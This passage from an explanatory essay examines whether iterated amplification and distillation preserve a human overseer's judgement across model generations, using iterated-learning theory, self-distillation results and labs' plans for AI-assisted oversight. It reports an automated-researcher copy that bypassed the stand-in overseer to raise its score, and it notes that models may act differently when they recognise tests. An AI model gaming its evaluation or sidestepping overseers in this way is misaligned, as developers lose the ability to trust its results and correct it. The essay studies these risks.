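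The Cogito models learn from slower and better versions of themselves, as X does, but no person splits the questions and weighs the replies in each round. The two projects also have different aims. Christiano and colleagues rely on the human because their tasks have no other standard for a good answer. Deep Cogito says its models' abilities depend less and less on the original overseer's limits, and presents this as an advantage. It also uses the method on tasks without checkable answers, but neither announcement explains how better answers are identified for these tasks. Outsiders can't easily find out, since the European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no training code, datasheet or peer-reviewed paper for a later version, Cogito v2.1.

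*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) examines whether a loop without a stronger teacher can take a model beyond its starting abilities. The model solved problems in a small language for transforming strings, an exact interpreter checked its solutions, and the model trained on those that passed. It improved in each round, but when the researchers allowed many attempts per problem, the original model overtook the trained one in every training run. Training had made good answers easier to reach without extending what the model could eventually find. "Amplifies" in the title refers to this effect, not to an overseer working with several copies of a model.

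This result complicates the claim that copying an improved target prevents drift. When extra computation only selects the best of a model's outputs, the target is better than a typical answer but still comes from a range of answers shaped by the model's prior. An interpreter can reject wrong solutions, but it can't add a consideration missing from the model's answers, such as the riders on a single route. In the 2018 scheme, H has to add such considerations.

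*SAGE-32B* (2026) uses the name more loosely for its "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline, which trains a model on five million examples of a larger model, DeepSeek, carrying out multi-step tasks, and on corrections of failed attempts. Because the better answers come from a different model, the pipeline is closer to ordinary distillation than to iterated amplification.

The loops in *RSI-Env* (2026) look more like a chain of learners. An AI agent inspects a model and the software around it, runs experiments and may submit an improved version. In the "Self" setting, the improved version becomes the next improver, so each generation builds the next. In the "Teacher" setting, a fixed outside system makes every update. Running both settings on the same task could show how much a constant outside influence contributes, although the outside system is an AI rather than a human overseer. Successors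 can also consult code and records from earlier rounds, in addition to their immediate predecessor's latest output.

### Plans for AI to help supervise its successors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say their leading models have contributed to their own development, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. The companies also plan to use AI in supervising later models, but their plans differ in the role they give the human overseer.

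Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, keeps an assisted overseer. An AI system helps people understand the reasons behind an output, for instance by debating an opponent that points out the output's flaws. People generally stay involved in training, evaluation and monitoring, though the plan leaves open how. Jacob Steinhardt makes a similar proposal in *Oversight Foundation Models* (2026), in which assistants would examine other models and report to people, for example on whether a model treats users differently after guessing their identity. These assistants help people judge a model's behaviour, whereas the copies of X in the 2018 scheme help answer the question itself.

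An assisted overseer can provide a better target only if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the evidence on AI-assisted oversight "promising but mixed". CriticGPT, a model that finds errors in other models' work, did better than individual people, but teams of people and CriticGPT did not do better than CriticGPT alone. This is only indirect evidence about the 2018 scheme, because a critic is different from a group of copies answering subquestions. Still, if H's involvement doesn't improve the answers, developers who want the most capable model have a reason to reduce H's role. Reducing it would weaken the feature that separates iterated amplification from a chain.

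Jan Leike of Anthropic puts more weight on delegation. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that to align superhuman AI, people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, because that model can work out how to align its more capable successors. Leike expects people to be able to understand a human-level model's research. If they couldn't understand later models' research, each generation would depend on the judgement of the one before, and the process would resemble a transmission chain more closely than the 2018 design does.

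Christiano describes a similar hope with less confidence. According to the summary of his interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution. In the lectures he published with Wiblin (*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026), he calls existing fixes "promising but partial".

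*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes experiments, conceptual research and direct work on a particular system, such as preparing its training data. Iterated amplification is direct work, because the assisted overseer's answers are the training data. The trial in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) was experimental research. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with guidance from a weaker one, which stood in for a human overseer. The score was the fraction of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance that the training closed. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days, and the copies reached 0.97 after five more days.

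Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. On some mathematics tasks, one copy found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it bypassed the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. The researchers disqualified this shortcut. The weak teacher stood in for the overseer, and removing the overseer to improve the score would defeat the purpose of iterated amplification.

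In August 2026, Anthropic reported a trial closer to direct work. AI agents devised training to reduce ten measurable alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, and their best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Benchmarks measured the success of the training, so the agents worked toward a standard people had set in advance rather than one an overseer applied to each answer. Anthropic did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. Such a test would show whether a correction survives later changes to the same model, but not whether it passes to a successor.

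OpenAI also wants its planned automated researcher to work on alignment, as the Arabic-language news site Khaberni reported in September 2026. The company warns that careless self-improvement could leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understand. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour in models, and fixed tests that track known failures across model generations. Repeating these tests could reveal drift in the behaviour they cover. But later models may find a test artificial that earlier models found realistic, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A stable score across generations is therefore weak evidence that behaviour in real use has stayed the same.

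## Does a wider channel stop drift or only delay it?

Each student in the bar-matching chains learned from 50 examples, and the learners in Kirby's language experiments saw at most 27 strings. Guo and colleagues' models learned from 50,000 passages in every generation. A passage also contains more information than a bar height. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a passage of 100 tokens gives a language model 100 predictions to get right.

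Distillation can widen the channel further by passing on the probability the teacher gave to every token, along with the token it chose. In the transit example, a recommendation is one draw from a rule that favours the single-route riders 90% of the time. A learner that could see the 90% could identify its predecessor's rule from just one question on which the rules disagree.

### How long the original lasts

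For learners who sample, extra data don't change where the chain ends up, because they make both kinds of error rarer by the same factor. In the transit example, the ratio between the two kinds of error stays at four to one, so the original's share still ends at 20%.

The time the chain takes to get there depends on the size of the errors. For two hypotheses, Griffiths and Kalish give a general formula for the fraction of the gap to the long-run share that remains after each copy, which was 0.53 with one recommendation:

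$$\lambda_2 = 1 - q(\text{rival} \mid \text{original}) - q(\text{original} \mid \text{rival})$$

This number is the second eigenvalue of the chain's transition matrix. As the two error rates approach zero, it approaches 1, and the gap almost stops shrinking.

| Recommendations each learner sees | Chance of mislearning the original | Second eigenvalue | Copies until the gap halves | Share holding the original after ten copies |
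|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.53 | 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 0.96 | 17 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.19% | 0.998 | 290 | 98% |
| 30 | 0.000004% | 0.99999995 | 13 million | over 99.99% |

*A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2005) reported the same pattern in simulations with the 260 languages for four meanings. With ten examples per learner, some structured languages stayed dominant for hundreds of generations, but over 10,000 generations the chain still visited each language about as often as the prior predicted.

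No developer will run 13 million rounds of iterated amplification. A delay that lasts many more rounds than the developer runs protects the overseer's judgement as well as a permanent guarantee would.

### A sample that grows with the logarithm of the generation

Chazelle and Wang went further and asked how much data would preserve the original forever. They start from a limit on the chance that a learner who sees $m$ observations from hypothesis $i$ adopts hypothesis $j$ instead:

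$$q(j \mid i) \le \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{p_j}{p_i}}\; e^{-d_{ij}^2 m/2}$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the prior probabilities, and $d_{ij}$ measures how easily data distinguish the two hypotheses. It is 0 if they produce identical data and 1 if they never produce the same data. For the two transit rules, $d^2$ is 0.64. With thirty recommendations, the chance of losing the original is therefore at most about 7 in 100,000 per generation. The true chance, in the last row of the table, is over a thousand times smaller.

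The important feature is the exponential. Each extra observation multiplies the limit by the same factor, about 0.73 in this case. With a fixed sample size, however, some chance of error remains in every generation, and in an endless chain a loss eventually becomes certain. Chazelle and Wang avoid this by letting the sample grow slowly. If there are $n$ hypotheses, the original has prior probability $p$, and the acceptable chance of ever losing it is $\varepsilon$, then it's enough for learner $t$ to see

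$$m_t = \frac{4}{d^2}\ln\frac{n\,t}{\varepsilon\, p}$$

observations, where $d$ is the distance from the original to its nearest rival. With a 5% total chance of failure, the transit example needs about 33 recommendations at generation 1, 48 at generation 10 and 76 at generation 1,000. Under this schedule, the limit on the error at generation $t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on never adds up to more than 1.65, so even an infinite line of learners runs only a small total risk.

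A learner with a strong prejudice against the original needs surprisingly little extra data to overcome it. If the original's prior probability were one in a million instead of 0.2, the first learner would need about 109 recommendations instead of 33. If it were zero, no amount of data would be enough.

### When a value is a weight

The choice between the two transit rules is all-or-nothing, but many value judgements are matters of degree. H might count a longer walk for a single-route rider as twice as bad as the same walk for someone with other options, or as 1.9 times as bad. Data can't reliably separate weights this close, so a learner's errors are small shifts instead of rare jumps.

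Chazelle and Wang analyse this case by assuming that the prior and the noise in the data both follow bell curves. The average learner's estimate is then a compromise between its predecessor's weight and the weight at the centre of the prior. The share that comes from the data is

$$\beta = \frac{m}{m + \sigma^2/\bar\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in one observation and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the variance of the prior. If the two are equal, a learner with 30 observations keeps 30/31 of the distance between H's weight and the prior's centre. Half the distance is gone after 21 copies. Thirty observations had protected the all-or-nothing rule for millions of copies.

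More data still delay drift here, but the delay grows in proportion to the sample size instead of exponentially. Ten thousand observations would extend the 21 copies to about 6,900. In Chazelle and Wang's analysis, preserving a weight indefinitely requires samples that grow slightly faster than the generation number. One version of their formula, which allows a drift of 5% of the distance to the prior, requires 60 observations at generation 1, about 1,900 at generation 10 and 1.9 million at generation 1,000.

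They also show that the growth can return to nearly logarithmic if each learner picks a teacher at random from all its predecessors, including the original. Developers could approximate this by keeping old models and their outputs. The guarantee covers only the average outcome, though, and individual learners may still differ from it.

For an AI project with ten or twenty rounds and thousands of relevant examples in each, even the slower calculation is reassuring, but the evidence from trained models is less so. By Guo and colleagues' estimates, ten times as many passages at most doubled the time their self-training chains would take to settle. If those extrapolations are roughly right, something other than random sampling error causes much of the drift. The sampling settings may be one cause, because they favor likely words in every generation, however many passages are produced.

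### Learners that pick the likeliest hypothesis

Sampling may also be the wrong model of a neural network. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the standard method for training these networks, can be interpreted as a search for the single hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. A learner that chooses this hypothesis is called a maximum a posteriori (MAP) learner, and Ren and colleagues' theory also assumes one.

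MAP learners also help to explain why computer simulations of language seem to conflict with the theorem about sampling learners. The theorem implies that the width of the channel makes no difference in the long run, but in simulations the width repeatedly determined what kind of language emerged. Kirby (2017) explains the simulation results in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*. A language of arbitrary pairings between words and meanings survives only if every learner sees every pairing. A narrow channel therefore favours regular languages, because learners who see enough of a regular pattern can fill in the rest.

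According to *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, a conference paper by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, whether a wider channel stops drift or only delays it depends on how learners choose a language. They simulated languages that put each of four meanings into one of four classes, much as verbs fall into conjugations. The prior made a completely regular language, with all its meanings in the same class, only 1.7 times as likely as a completely irregular one. Because there are few completely regular languages, together they held about 2% of the prior. In chains of MAP learners, which choose the most probable language given the prior and their observations, the combined long-run share of regular languages was 58% with ten observations per learner, 70% with six and 84% with three. A 2007 journal article with the same title, by Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, also concludes that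 cultural transmission can magnify weak biases.

The transit rules show how this happens. If each learner sees one recommendation and the two rules agree on nine designs out of ten, then nine times out of ten the recommendation gives no evidence of which rule its maker held. In those cases a sampling learner still adopts the original 20% of the time, but a MAP learner always picks the rival, because the rival has the higher prior. The original's long-run share falls to 1%. The share would be 1% even if the original's prior were 0.49, because a MAP learner picks the more probable hypothesis however small the difference. With ten recommendations per learner the share rises to 9%, so for MAP learners the amount of data changes the outcome of drift as well as its speed.

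*Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that, in general, the strength of a bias may be unrelated to the strength of its effect on the languages people speak. So a test showing only a slight preference in a model would not prove the preference harmless over many rounds of distillation. However, *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* says that weak biases are magnified under specific conditions. A wide channel full of relevant data is not one of them. When the data clearly favour one hypothesis, a MAP learner copies more faithfully than a sampling one.

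### Ten thousand examples and nothing about the riders

Everything therefore depends on how many of the examples are relevant. Suppose the two transit rules disagree on only one design in 10,000, and each learner sees 10,000 recommendations about designs picked at random. The chance that none of them involves such a design is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

In those cases, the learner can rely only on its prior. Averaged over all samples, a sampling learner with 10,000 recommendations mislearns the original 47% of the time, compared with 37% for a learner with a single recommendation that is certain to be relevant. Each new learner faces the same risk, so the chance that ten in a row all see at least one relevant design is about 1%.

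Chazelle and Wang's formula reflects the same difficulty through the distance between the hypotheses. Because the rules now produce almost identical data, $d^2$ falls from 0.64 to 0.00008, and the first learner needs about 265,000 recommendations instead of 33. Their second theorem removes the dependence on this distance by allowing learners to settle on a close approximation of the original, but it measures closeness across all the data. The rule that ignores the riders differs from the original so rarely that it would count as a success under almost any practical tolerance, even though the overseer's complaint is that the model fails a small group of people in a few cities.

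Not every rare case is at risk. Readers can understand "cyan pentagon", Kirby's example of a phrase that never occurs in the books Google has indexed, because they know both words and how English combines them. X could likewise handle an unfamiliar district correctly if H's judgement about it follows from principles that show up in ordinary cases. The judgements at risk are exceptions that nothing else in the data implies. Irregular past tenses are exceptions of this kind, and the most common English verbs have kept theirs while rarer verbs tend to be regular. When Dowman and colleagues made some meanings more common than others in their simulations, irregular forms also survived more often for the common ones.

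Developers can protect a known exception by adding questions about it to the training data. If those questions made up 1% of a set of 10,000, the learner would see about 100 of them, compared with 33 in the earlier calculation. But someone has to think of the exception first. If no training question distinguishes the two rules, a larger sample doesn't even delay the loss, because the first copy already answers according to its prior on questions where the rules differ.

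Griffiths and Kalish's simulation of 260 languages included an exact case of this. Four of the unstructured languages happened to match signals to meanings in the same way as the four structured ones, so no amount of data could distinguish each unstructured language from its structured counterpart. Such ambiguity is harmless as long as both candidates give the same answers, but two versions of H's judgement may differ on a question that X meets, perhaps in a later round when the questions are harder.

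The learner must also be able to represent the original. Chazelle and Wang's first theorem assumes that the rule to be preserved is one of the hypotheses the learner considers. A model too small to track both citywide averages and the exceptions for single-route riders would settle on the best approximation it could represent. A million more training examples would only make it produce that approximation more consistently.

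Iterated amplification adds a complication because preserving H's judgement depends on the width of the link from H to H′, which is narrow. Most of X's training answers depend on H′, which had only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task to learn from in the 2018 experiments. A type of case that came up once in 10,000 queries would be missing from 55% of samples of 6,000 and 9% of samples of 24,000. If H′ has no examples of how H treats single-route riders, X can't learn this from H′, even from a million answers.

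### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A wide channel may also carry things nobody meant to send. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers alone. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the same one. They called this subliminal learning and found it only when teacher and student came from the same starting model, or from closely matched ones. Iterated amplification can easily meet that condition, because each version of X either continues from the last or may start from the same base model.

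In this case, the student becomes more like its teacher, the opposite of returning to the prior. But if an earlier round has already changed X in an unwanted way, the same mechanism could help preserve the change. H could read every transit recommendation, find nothing wrong, and still approve data that pass on the change.

Later work suggests the effect is real but fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, using 10,000 lists of numbers per dataset and a filter that kept only three-digit numbers and separators. They trained the students with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and learns a small set of additions to them. The higher the rank of these additions, the more they can change. One student, a version of Qwen, named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. Training on numbers from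 a teacher that favored wolves raised this to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights.

It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction given before a conversation. The 50.4% came from a student that saw the same default Qwen prompt during training and testing. With no system prompt in the test, the same student named wolves in 12.9% of answers. When both training and testing used a prompt telling the model it was ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9% at rank 8. Nief and colleagues traced the effect largely to the words shared by training and testing. When they switched off the learned additions at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt and left them on everywhere else, the preference mostly disappeared.

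The word "artifact" in Nief and colleagues' title fits these open models better than it fits models in general. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but Nief and colleagues could not test their explanation there because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them. Schrodi and colleagues, whose results Nief and colleagues summarise, found that the signal travelled through the few tokens on which teacher and student would have made different predictions, and that hiding those tokens during training removed the effect. This possible remedy would be hard to use in iterated amplification, because X is supposed to learn from the answers on which it and its target differ.

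Each of these experiments made only one copy, from a teacher deliberately given a strong preference. Nobody has shown that a weak trait would survive ten rounds of such copying. The 2018 design trained all of X's weights, and Nief and colleagues no longer found the effect when all weights were trained. Developers who used LoRA in each round to save computation, and kept the same system prompt throughout, would come closer to the conditions under which the effect was strongest.

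## Does an explicit training loss hold the copy to its target?

A wide channel supplies examples, but what a network does with them depends on its training loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the target answers. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this number. Most human chains have no equivalent. The people who redrew Bartlett's owl never found out how far their copies had strayed, whereas training corrects X on every question, usually several times.

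In distillation, the targets come from the teacher. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $p(y \mid x)$ the student's probability. A common loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over $N$ training questions:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{y} q(y \mid x_i)\,\log\frac{q(y \mid x_i)}{p(y \mid x_i)}$$

It is zero only if the student's probabilities equal the teacher's on every question in the set.

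Having a loss doesn't take a network outside the theory of iterated learning. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives

$$-\log P(h \mid d) = -\log P(d \mid h) - \log P(h) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is a training loss, since it measures how badly a hypothesis fits the data, and the second is the prior. A MAP learner minimises their sum, so the chains of MAP learners that magnified weak biases already had a training loss. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that language model training methods with quite different losses all raise the probability of the predecessor's outputs, and so favour hypotheses that would have produced them.

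### Answers, probabilities and the student's own attempts

The simplest form of distillation trains the student to reproduce answers sampled from the teacher. It needs only text, so it works even when the teacher is a person. A second form trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, which requires access to the teacher's internals. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the white-box setting. H has no token probabilities to match, and those of H′ reflect both H's uncertainty and what H′ has failed to learn about H.

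Both forms have a weakness when answers are long. In training, the student continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this can lead it away from anything in its training examples. An early mistake may leave it with a partial answer that the teacher never showed it how to continue.

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer and the teacher score it token by token. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, report that the developers of the language models Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use it. The usual loss swaps the two sets of probabilities:

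$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The swap matters for rare answers. Suppose the teacher mentions single-route riders in 1% of its answers to some question, and the student mentions them in 0.01%. The original loss is then 0.036, and the swapped loss is 0.009. As the student's probability falls toward zero, the original loss grows without limit, but the swapped loss never exceeds about 0.01. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* describes the swapped loss as mode-seeking, because it concentrates the student on the teacher's most probable answers. A method that corrects the student's own slips with this loss therefore penalizes the student only slightly for dropping something the teacher seldom says.

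At each step of a mathematical answer, Li and colleagues compared the student's 16 most probable next tokens with the teacher's. In a successful run, the overlap rose from about 72% to over 91%, and the shared tokens held 97–99% of both models' probability. Training on the shared tokens alone gave nearly the full benefit, while training only on the unshared tokens gave much less. If the same holds outside mathematics, this training would have the least effect on considerations that the teacher sometimes raises and the student almost never does.

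A student can also fail to improve under an explicit training loss. In one comparison, a student with 1.5 billion parameters learned from either of two teachers. The first was a model of the same size with further training by reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the accuracy gap between itself and this teacher. The second had seven billion parameters and was slightly more accurate, yet the student did not improve at all. The larger teacher's scores separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the smaller teacher's did. Li and colleagues suspect that the larger teacher's corrections to different tokens partly cancelled out, but they have not checked this.

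The scores also become less useful as an answer gets longer. Li and colleagues had the teacher take over from the student partway through an answer. The teacher's continuation was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but only two points more accurate after 16,000. This is a problem for iterated amplification if X has to reason at length, because the teacher's scores are less able to correct mistakes that come later in the answer.

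When the teacher supplies only text, developers need another way to score the student's attempts. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* trains a second network to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses rubrics based on the teacher's answers. Either method could work with a human H.

### One exception in a thousand

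Suppose H's rule for judging transit designs has an exception that applies to 1 design in 1,000. X has learned the rest of the rule but disagrees with its target on 2% of training questions for ordinary reasons. If X also drops the exception, its error rises to 2.1%. On a test of 10,000 questions, chance shifts a 2% error rate by about 0.14 percentage points. Telling 2.0% from 2.1% with reasonable confidence would take about 160,000 questions for each version of X, and the result would show that X had got worse but not that it had lost the exception.

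The KL loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than an error count does. If the target is certain of the exceptional answer and X gives it a probability of 0.01%, the loss on that question is 9.2. This adds only 0.009 to the average loss over 1,000 questions, but training can still reduce it, and a large enough network that sees the question repeatedly may well learn the exception. X could therefore have a 2% error rate whether it kept every exception or none, and developers can find out how many it kept only by testing the exceptions separately.

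*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how closely students match their teachers in image classification. It used identical networks for teacher and student, so the student had the capacity to copy the teacher perfectly. With a small network that recognised handwritten characters, and up to about 700,000 images for the student to learn from, the two agreed on over 99% of test images. With a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, agreement never came close to that figure, even when the student also learned from machine-generated images.

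Stanton and colleagues found similar gaps with other network designs, a larger collection of photographs and film reviews. They attributed much of the problem to optimisation, because training failed to find weights that matched the teacher even on the training data. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement between student and teacher always fell short of 100%. These studies tested classifiers, not language models writing long answers, but they are the clearest evidence that a student able to copy its teacher exactly may still not do so.

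Some of the imperfect copies were more accurate than their teachers. Stanton and colleagues point out that this is possible only because the copying failed. Such a copy is useful when the goal is accuracy, but less useful when the goal is to preserve the judgement of a particular person, H, because training may have removed H's exceptions along with H's mistakes.

High agreement is also weaker evidence of learning than it seems. Two models that are 75% and 95% accurate must agree on at least 70% of questions, even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained another student on a different teacher and checked how often it agreed with the original teacher. The same control would work for X. If X agrees with H no more often than a model trained on another competent planner does, the agreement comes from facts that any competent planner would get right, and X may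 have learned nothing particular to H.

The loss compares each model only with its immediate teacher. Suppose each model in a pure chain agrees with that teacher on 98% of questions. If errors are independent across rounds and no later copy undoes them, the tenth copy agrees with the original on only about 82% (0.98¹⁰), though the loss looks the same in every round. If an exception disappears in round three, the round-four model isn't penalized for omitting it, because its teacher omits it too. A copy that restored it would get a higher loss. In iterated amplification, the target also contains new input from H or H′, which could reintroduce the exception, but the loss itself does nothing to bring it back.

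### What happens when distillation repeats

In self-distillation, teacher and student have the same architecture, and each student can become the next teacher. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyzes repeated rounds of this on a model that fits a curve to data points. Training picks the curve with the lowest penalty, for instance the smoothest, among all those whose average squared error is within a tolerance $\epsilon$. That curve's values at the same points become the targets for the next round, and the original targets are not used again.

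Any set of targets is a sum of basic patterns, some cheap under the penalty and others expensive. Each round multiplies the strength of pattern $k$ by

$$\frac{d_k}{d_k + c}$$

where $d_k$ is large for cheap patterns and small for expensive ones, and $c$ is a positive number that depends on the tolerance. With $c$ held constant, the consequences are easy to compute:

| Pattern | Kept after 1 round | After 5 | After 10 |
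|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap ($d_k = 99c$) | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| Moderately expensive ($d_k = 9c$) | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| Expensive ($d_k = c$) | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

In the actual theory, $c$ tends to grow as the targets shrink, which speeds up the decline. The model has fewer and fewer patterns to work with. At first this helps, because fitting random noise takes many heavily penalized patterns. Later rounds also remove real detail, and eventually the targets are so small that a flat line at zero falls within the tolerance. In one example, with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the fit improved, then became too flat, and collapsed after four rounds. An exception that applies to a few unusual designs would probably be heavily penalized, since the curve has to bend sharply to fit it.

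The training loss offers some protection. If every student fits its targets exactly, nothing changes from one round to the next. If some error is tolerated, cutting it to a hundredth of its previous value guarantees about ten times as many rounds before the collapse.

Mobahi and colleagues also ran more than ten rounds with image classifiers. Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds, while accuracy on new images rose and then declined. They saw the same pattern with cross-entropy, which differs from the KL loss above only by an amount the student can't change. Their proofs, however, cover only squared error, and they assume an explicit penalty and the same inputs in every round. The theory's link to neural networks is strongest for extremely wide ones.

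Later work changed these assumptions one at a time. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) removed the penalty and gave each student fresh inputs labelled by the previous model. They studied linear models with more parameters than training examples. Many parameter settings fit the targets perfectly in such models, and training picks the smallest, so every student has a training loss of exactly zero. The original signal still fades because each set of inputs leaves some directions in the parameter space unconstrained, and the student sets its parameters to zero in those directions.

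How fast the signal fades depends on how much the inputs vary along it. If $s$ is that variation relative to other directions, and $\tau$ is the ratio of parameters to examples minus one, the share of the signal left after the first fit and $t$ rounds of self-training is

$$\left(\frac{s}{s+\tau}\right)^{t+1}$$

With twice as many parameters as examples, $\tau$ is 1. After ten rounds, a signal with $s = 25$ keeps 65% of its strength, and one with $s = 4$ keeps 9%. Noise from the original labels also declines, usually faster, so the error again falls before it rises. When examples outnumber parameters, each student recovers its teacher exactly, so there is no drift. It's hard to say which case applies to a real distillation run, because nobody can count a network's effective parameters so simply. But the result shows that a perfect training score in every round doesn't always preserve the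 original.

Other researchers kept some of the original labels in each round of training, which amounts to consulting H again. *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* (Borup and Andersen, 2021) proves that with a fixed share of these labels, the model settles on a simplified solution instead of collapsing to zero. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) and *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) show that for linear models, extra rounds need never hurt if developers choose the best mix of original labels and model outputs each time. Choosing that mix requires a way to estimate the error against correct answers.

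### A student that keeps its weights

Most of this evidence concerns learners that start from scratch. Borup and Andersen started each network in their experiments from random weights, and Guo and colleagues used a new learner in every generation. The 2018 version of X keeps its weights, so it has a memory that a chain of different people lacks.

This breaks the assumption in Griffiths and Kalish's theorem that every learner starts from the same prior. If one learner continues through all the rounds, its conclusions after one round become its prior for the next:

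$$P_{n+1}(h) = P_n(h \mid d_n)$$

There is no longer a fixed prior for the chain to return to.

In the example with two transit rules, X starts with a probability of 0.2 for the original rule. H, who holds that rule, gives X three recommendations and then leaves. X then repeatedly picks a rule according to its current probabilities, produces one recommendation from it, and trains on that recommendation as if it were new evidence. Averaged across runs, X's probability for the original rule stays the same, because X's expectations about its own output are correct. But within each run the probability drifts until X is practically certain of one rule. The chance that X ends up with the original rule equals the probability X gave it when H left.

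If all three of H's recommendations favoured the riders, that probability is 99.5%. If two of the three went against them, it is under 3%. Averaged over all the recommendations H might have made, X ends up with the original rule 89% of the time, compared with 20% in a chain of fresh learners. In the other 11% of cases, X is stuck with the rival rule. After 100 rounds in that state, H would need to supply about 100 new recommendations to bring X back to even odds, whereas a single favourable recommendation raises a fresh learner from 20% to 69%. Retained memory therefore protects whatever X had learned when H stepped back, whether or not it was correct.

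Real networks don't store such an exact tally, and new training can overwrite old. Li and colleagues took a model that reinforcement learning had made better at mathematics and distilled it toward its own earlier version. The student started with all its improved weights, yet its performance fell back almost exactly to the earlier version's level. They repeated the test with a larger teacher that scored slightly higher than the student, and the student fell to about the same level as in the first test. The loss rewarded resemblance to the teacher's way of reasoning, even where that made the student worse at the task.

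This suggests that keeping its weights helps X preserve some exceptions more than others. If a round's questions include none about single-route riders, a fresh learner falls back on its prior, while an X that kept its weights may still retain the exception. If H′ has begun to answer questions about those riders wrongly, X will probably lose the exception soon, because it is now trained on those answers.

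## Does renewed access to the original overseer prevent drift?

Bartlett showed the owl to the first participant and to nobody else. If he had shown it to every participant, next to the previous drawing, a cat would have been much less likely to replace it. Iterated amplification offers similar access by letting H contribute in every round. If $e$ stands for H's contribution, the probability of moving from hypothesis $j$ to hypothesis $i$ becomes

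$$q_H(i \mid j) = \sum_{d}\sum_{e} P(i \mid d, e)\,P(d \mid j)\,P(e \mid H)$$

where $P(e \mid H)$ is the probability that someone with H's judgement would contribute $e$. Each step now depends on H as well as on the previous learner, so H's influence doesn't fade as the chain grows.

### A pull in each direction

A simple model illustrates how much difference this could make. Let $x$ measure how far X's judgement has moved from H's judgement, at 0, toward X's prior, at 1. In each round, copying moves X a fraction $b$ of the remaining way toward the prior. Contact with H then moves it a fraction $a$ of the way back:

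$$x_{n+1} = (1-a)\bigl(x_n + b(1-x_n)\bigr)$$

X stops moving when the two steps cancel, at

$$x^* = \frac{(1-a)\,b}{a+b-ab}$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ here are invented, and no experiment has measured them for iterated amplification. With $b$ = 0.05, X moves this far toward its prior:

| Fraction recovered per round ($a$) | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 92% | 100% |
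| 0.05 | 31% | 48% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Any regular contact with H keeps X from drifting all the way to the prior, no matter how many rounds follow. But weak contact still leaves X about halfway there, and only complete correction ($a$ = 1) removes the drift. When $a$ and $b$ are small, where X settles depends mostly on the ratio of $b$ to $a$, so better copying also helps. If a wide channel cut $b$ to 0.005, even $a$ = 0.05 would hold X at 9% of the way to the prior.

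A real judgement has many parts, each with its own $a$ and $b$. X's weight on total construction cost might settle very close to H's while its weight on single-route riders drifts all the way to the prior, because H sees questions about cost in every round but almost never sees questions about those riders.

### Fresh evidence mixed with a predecessor's examples

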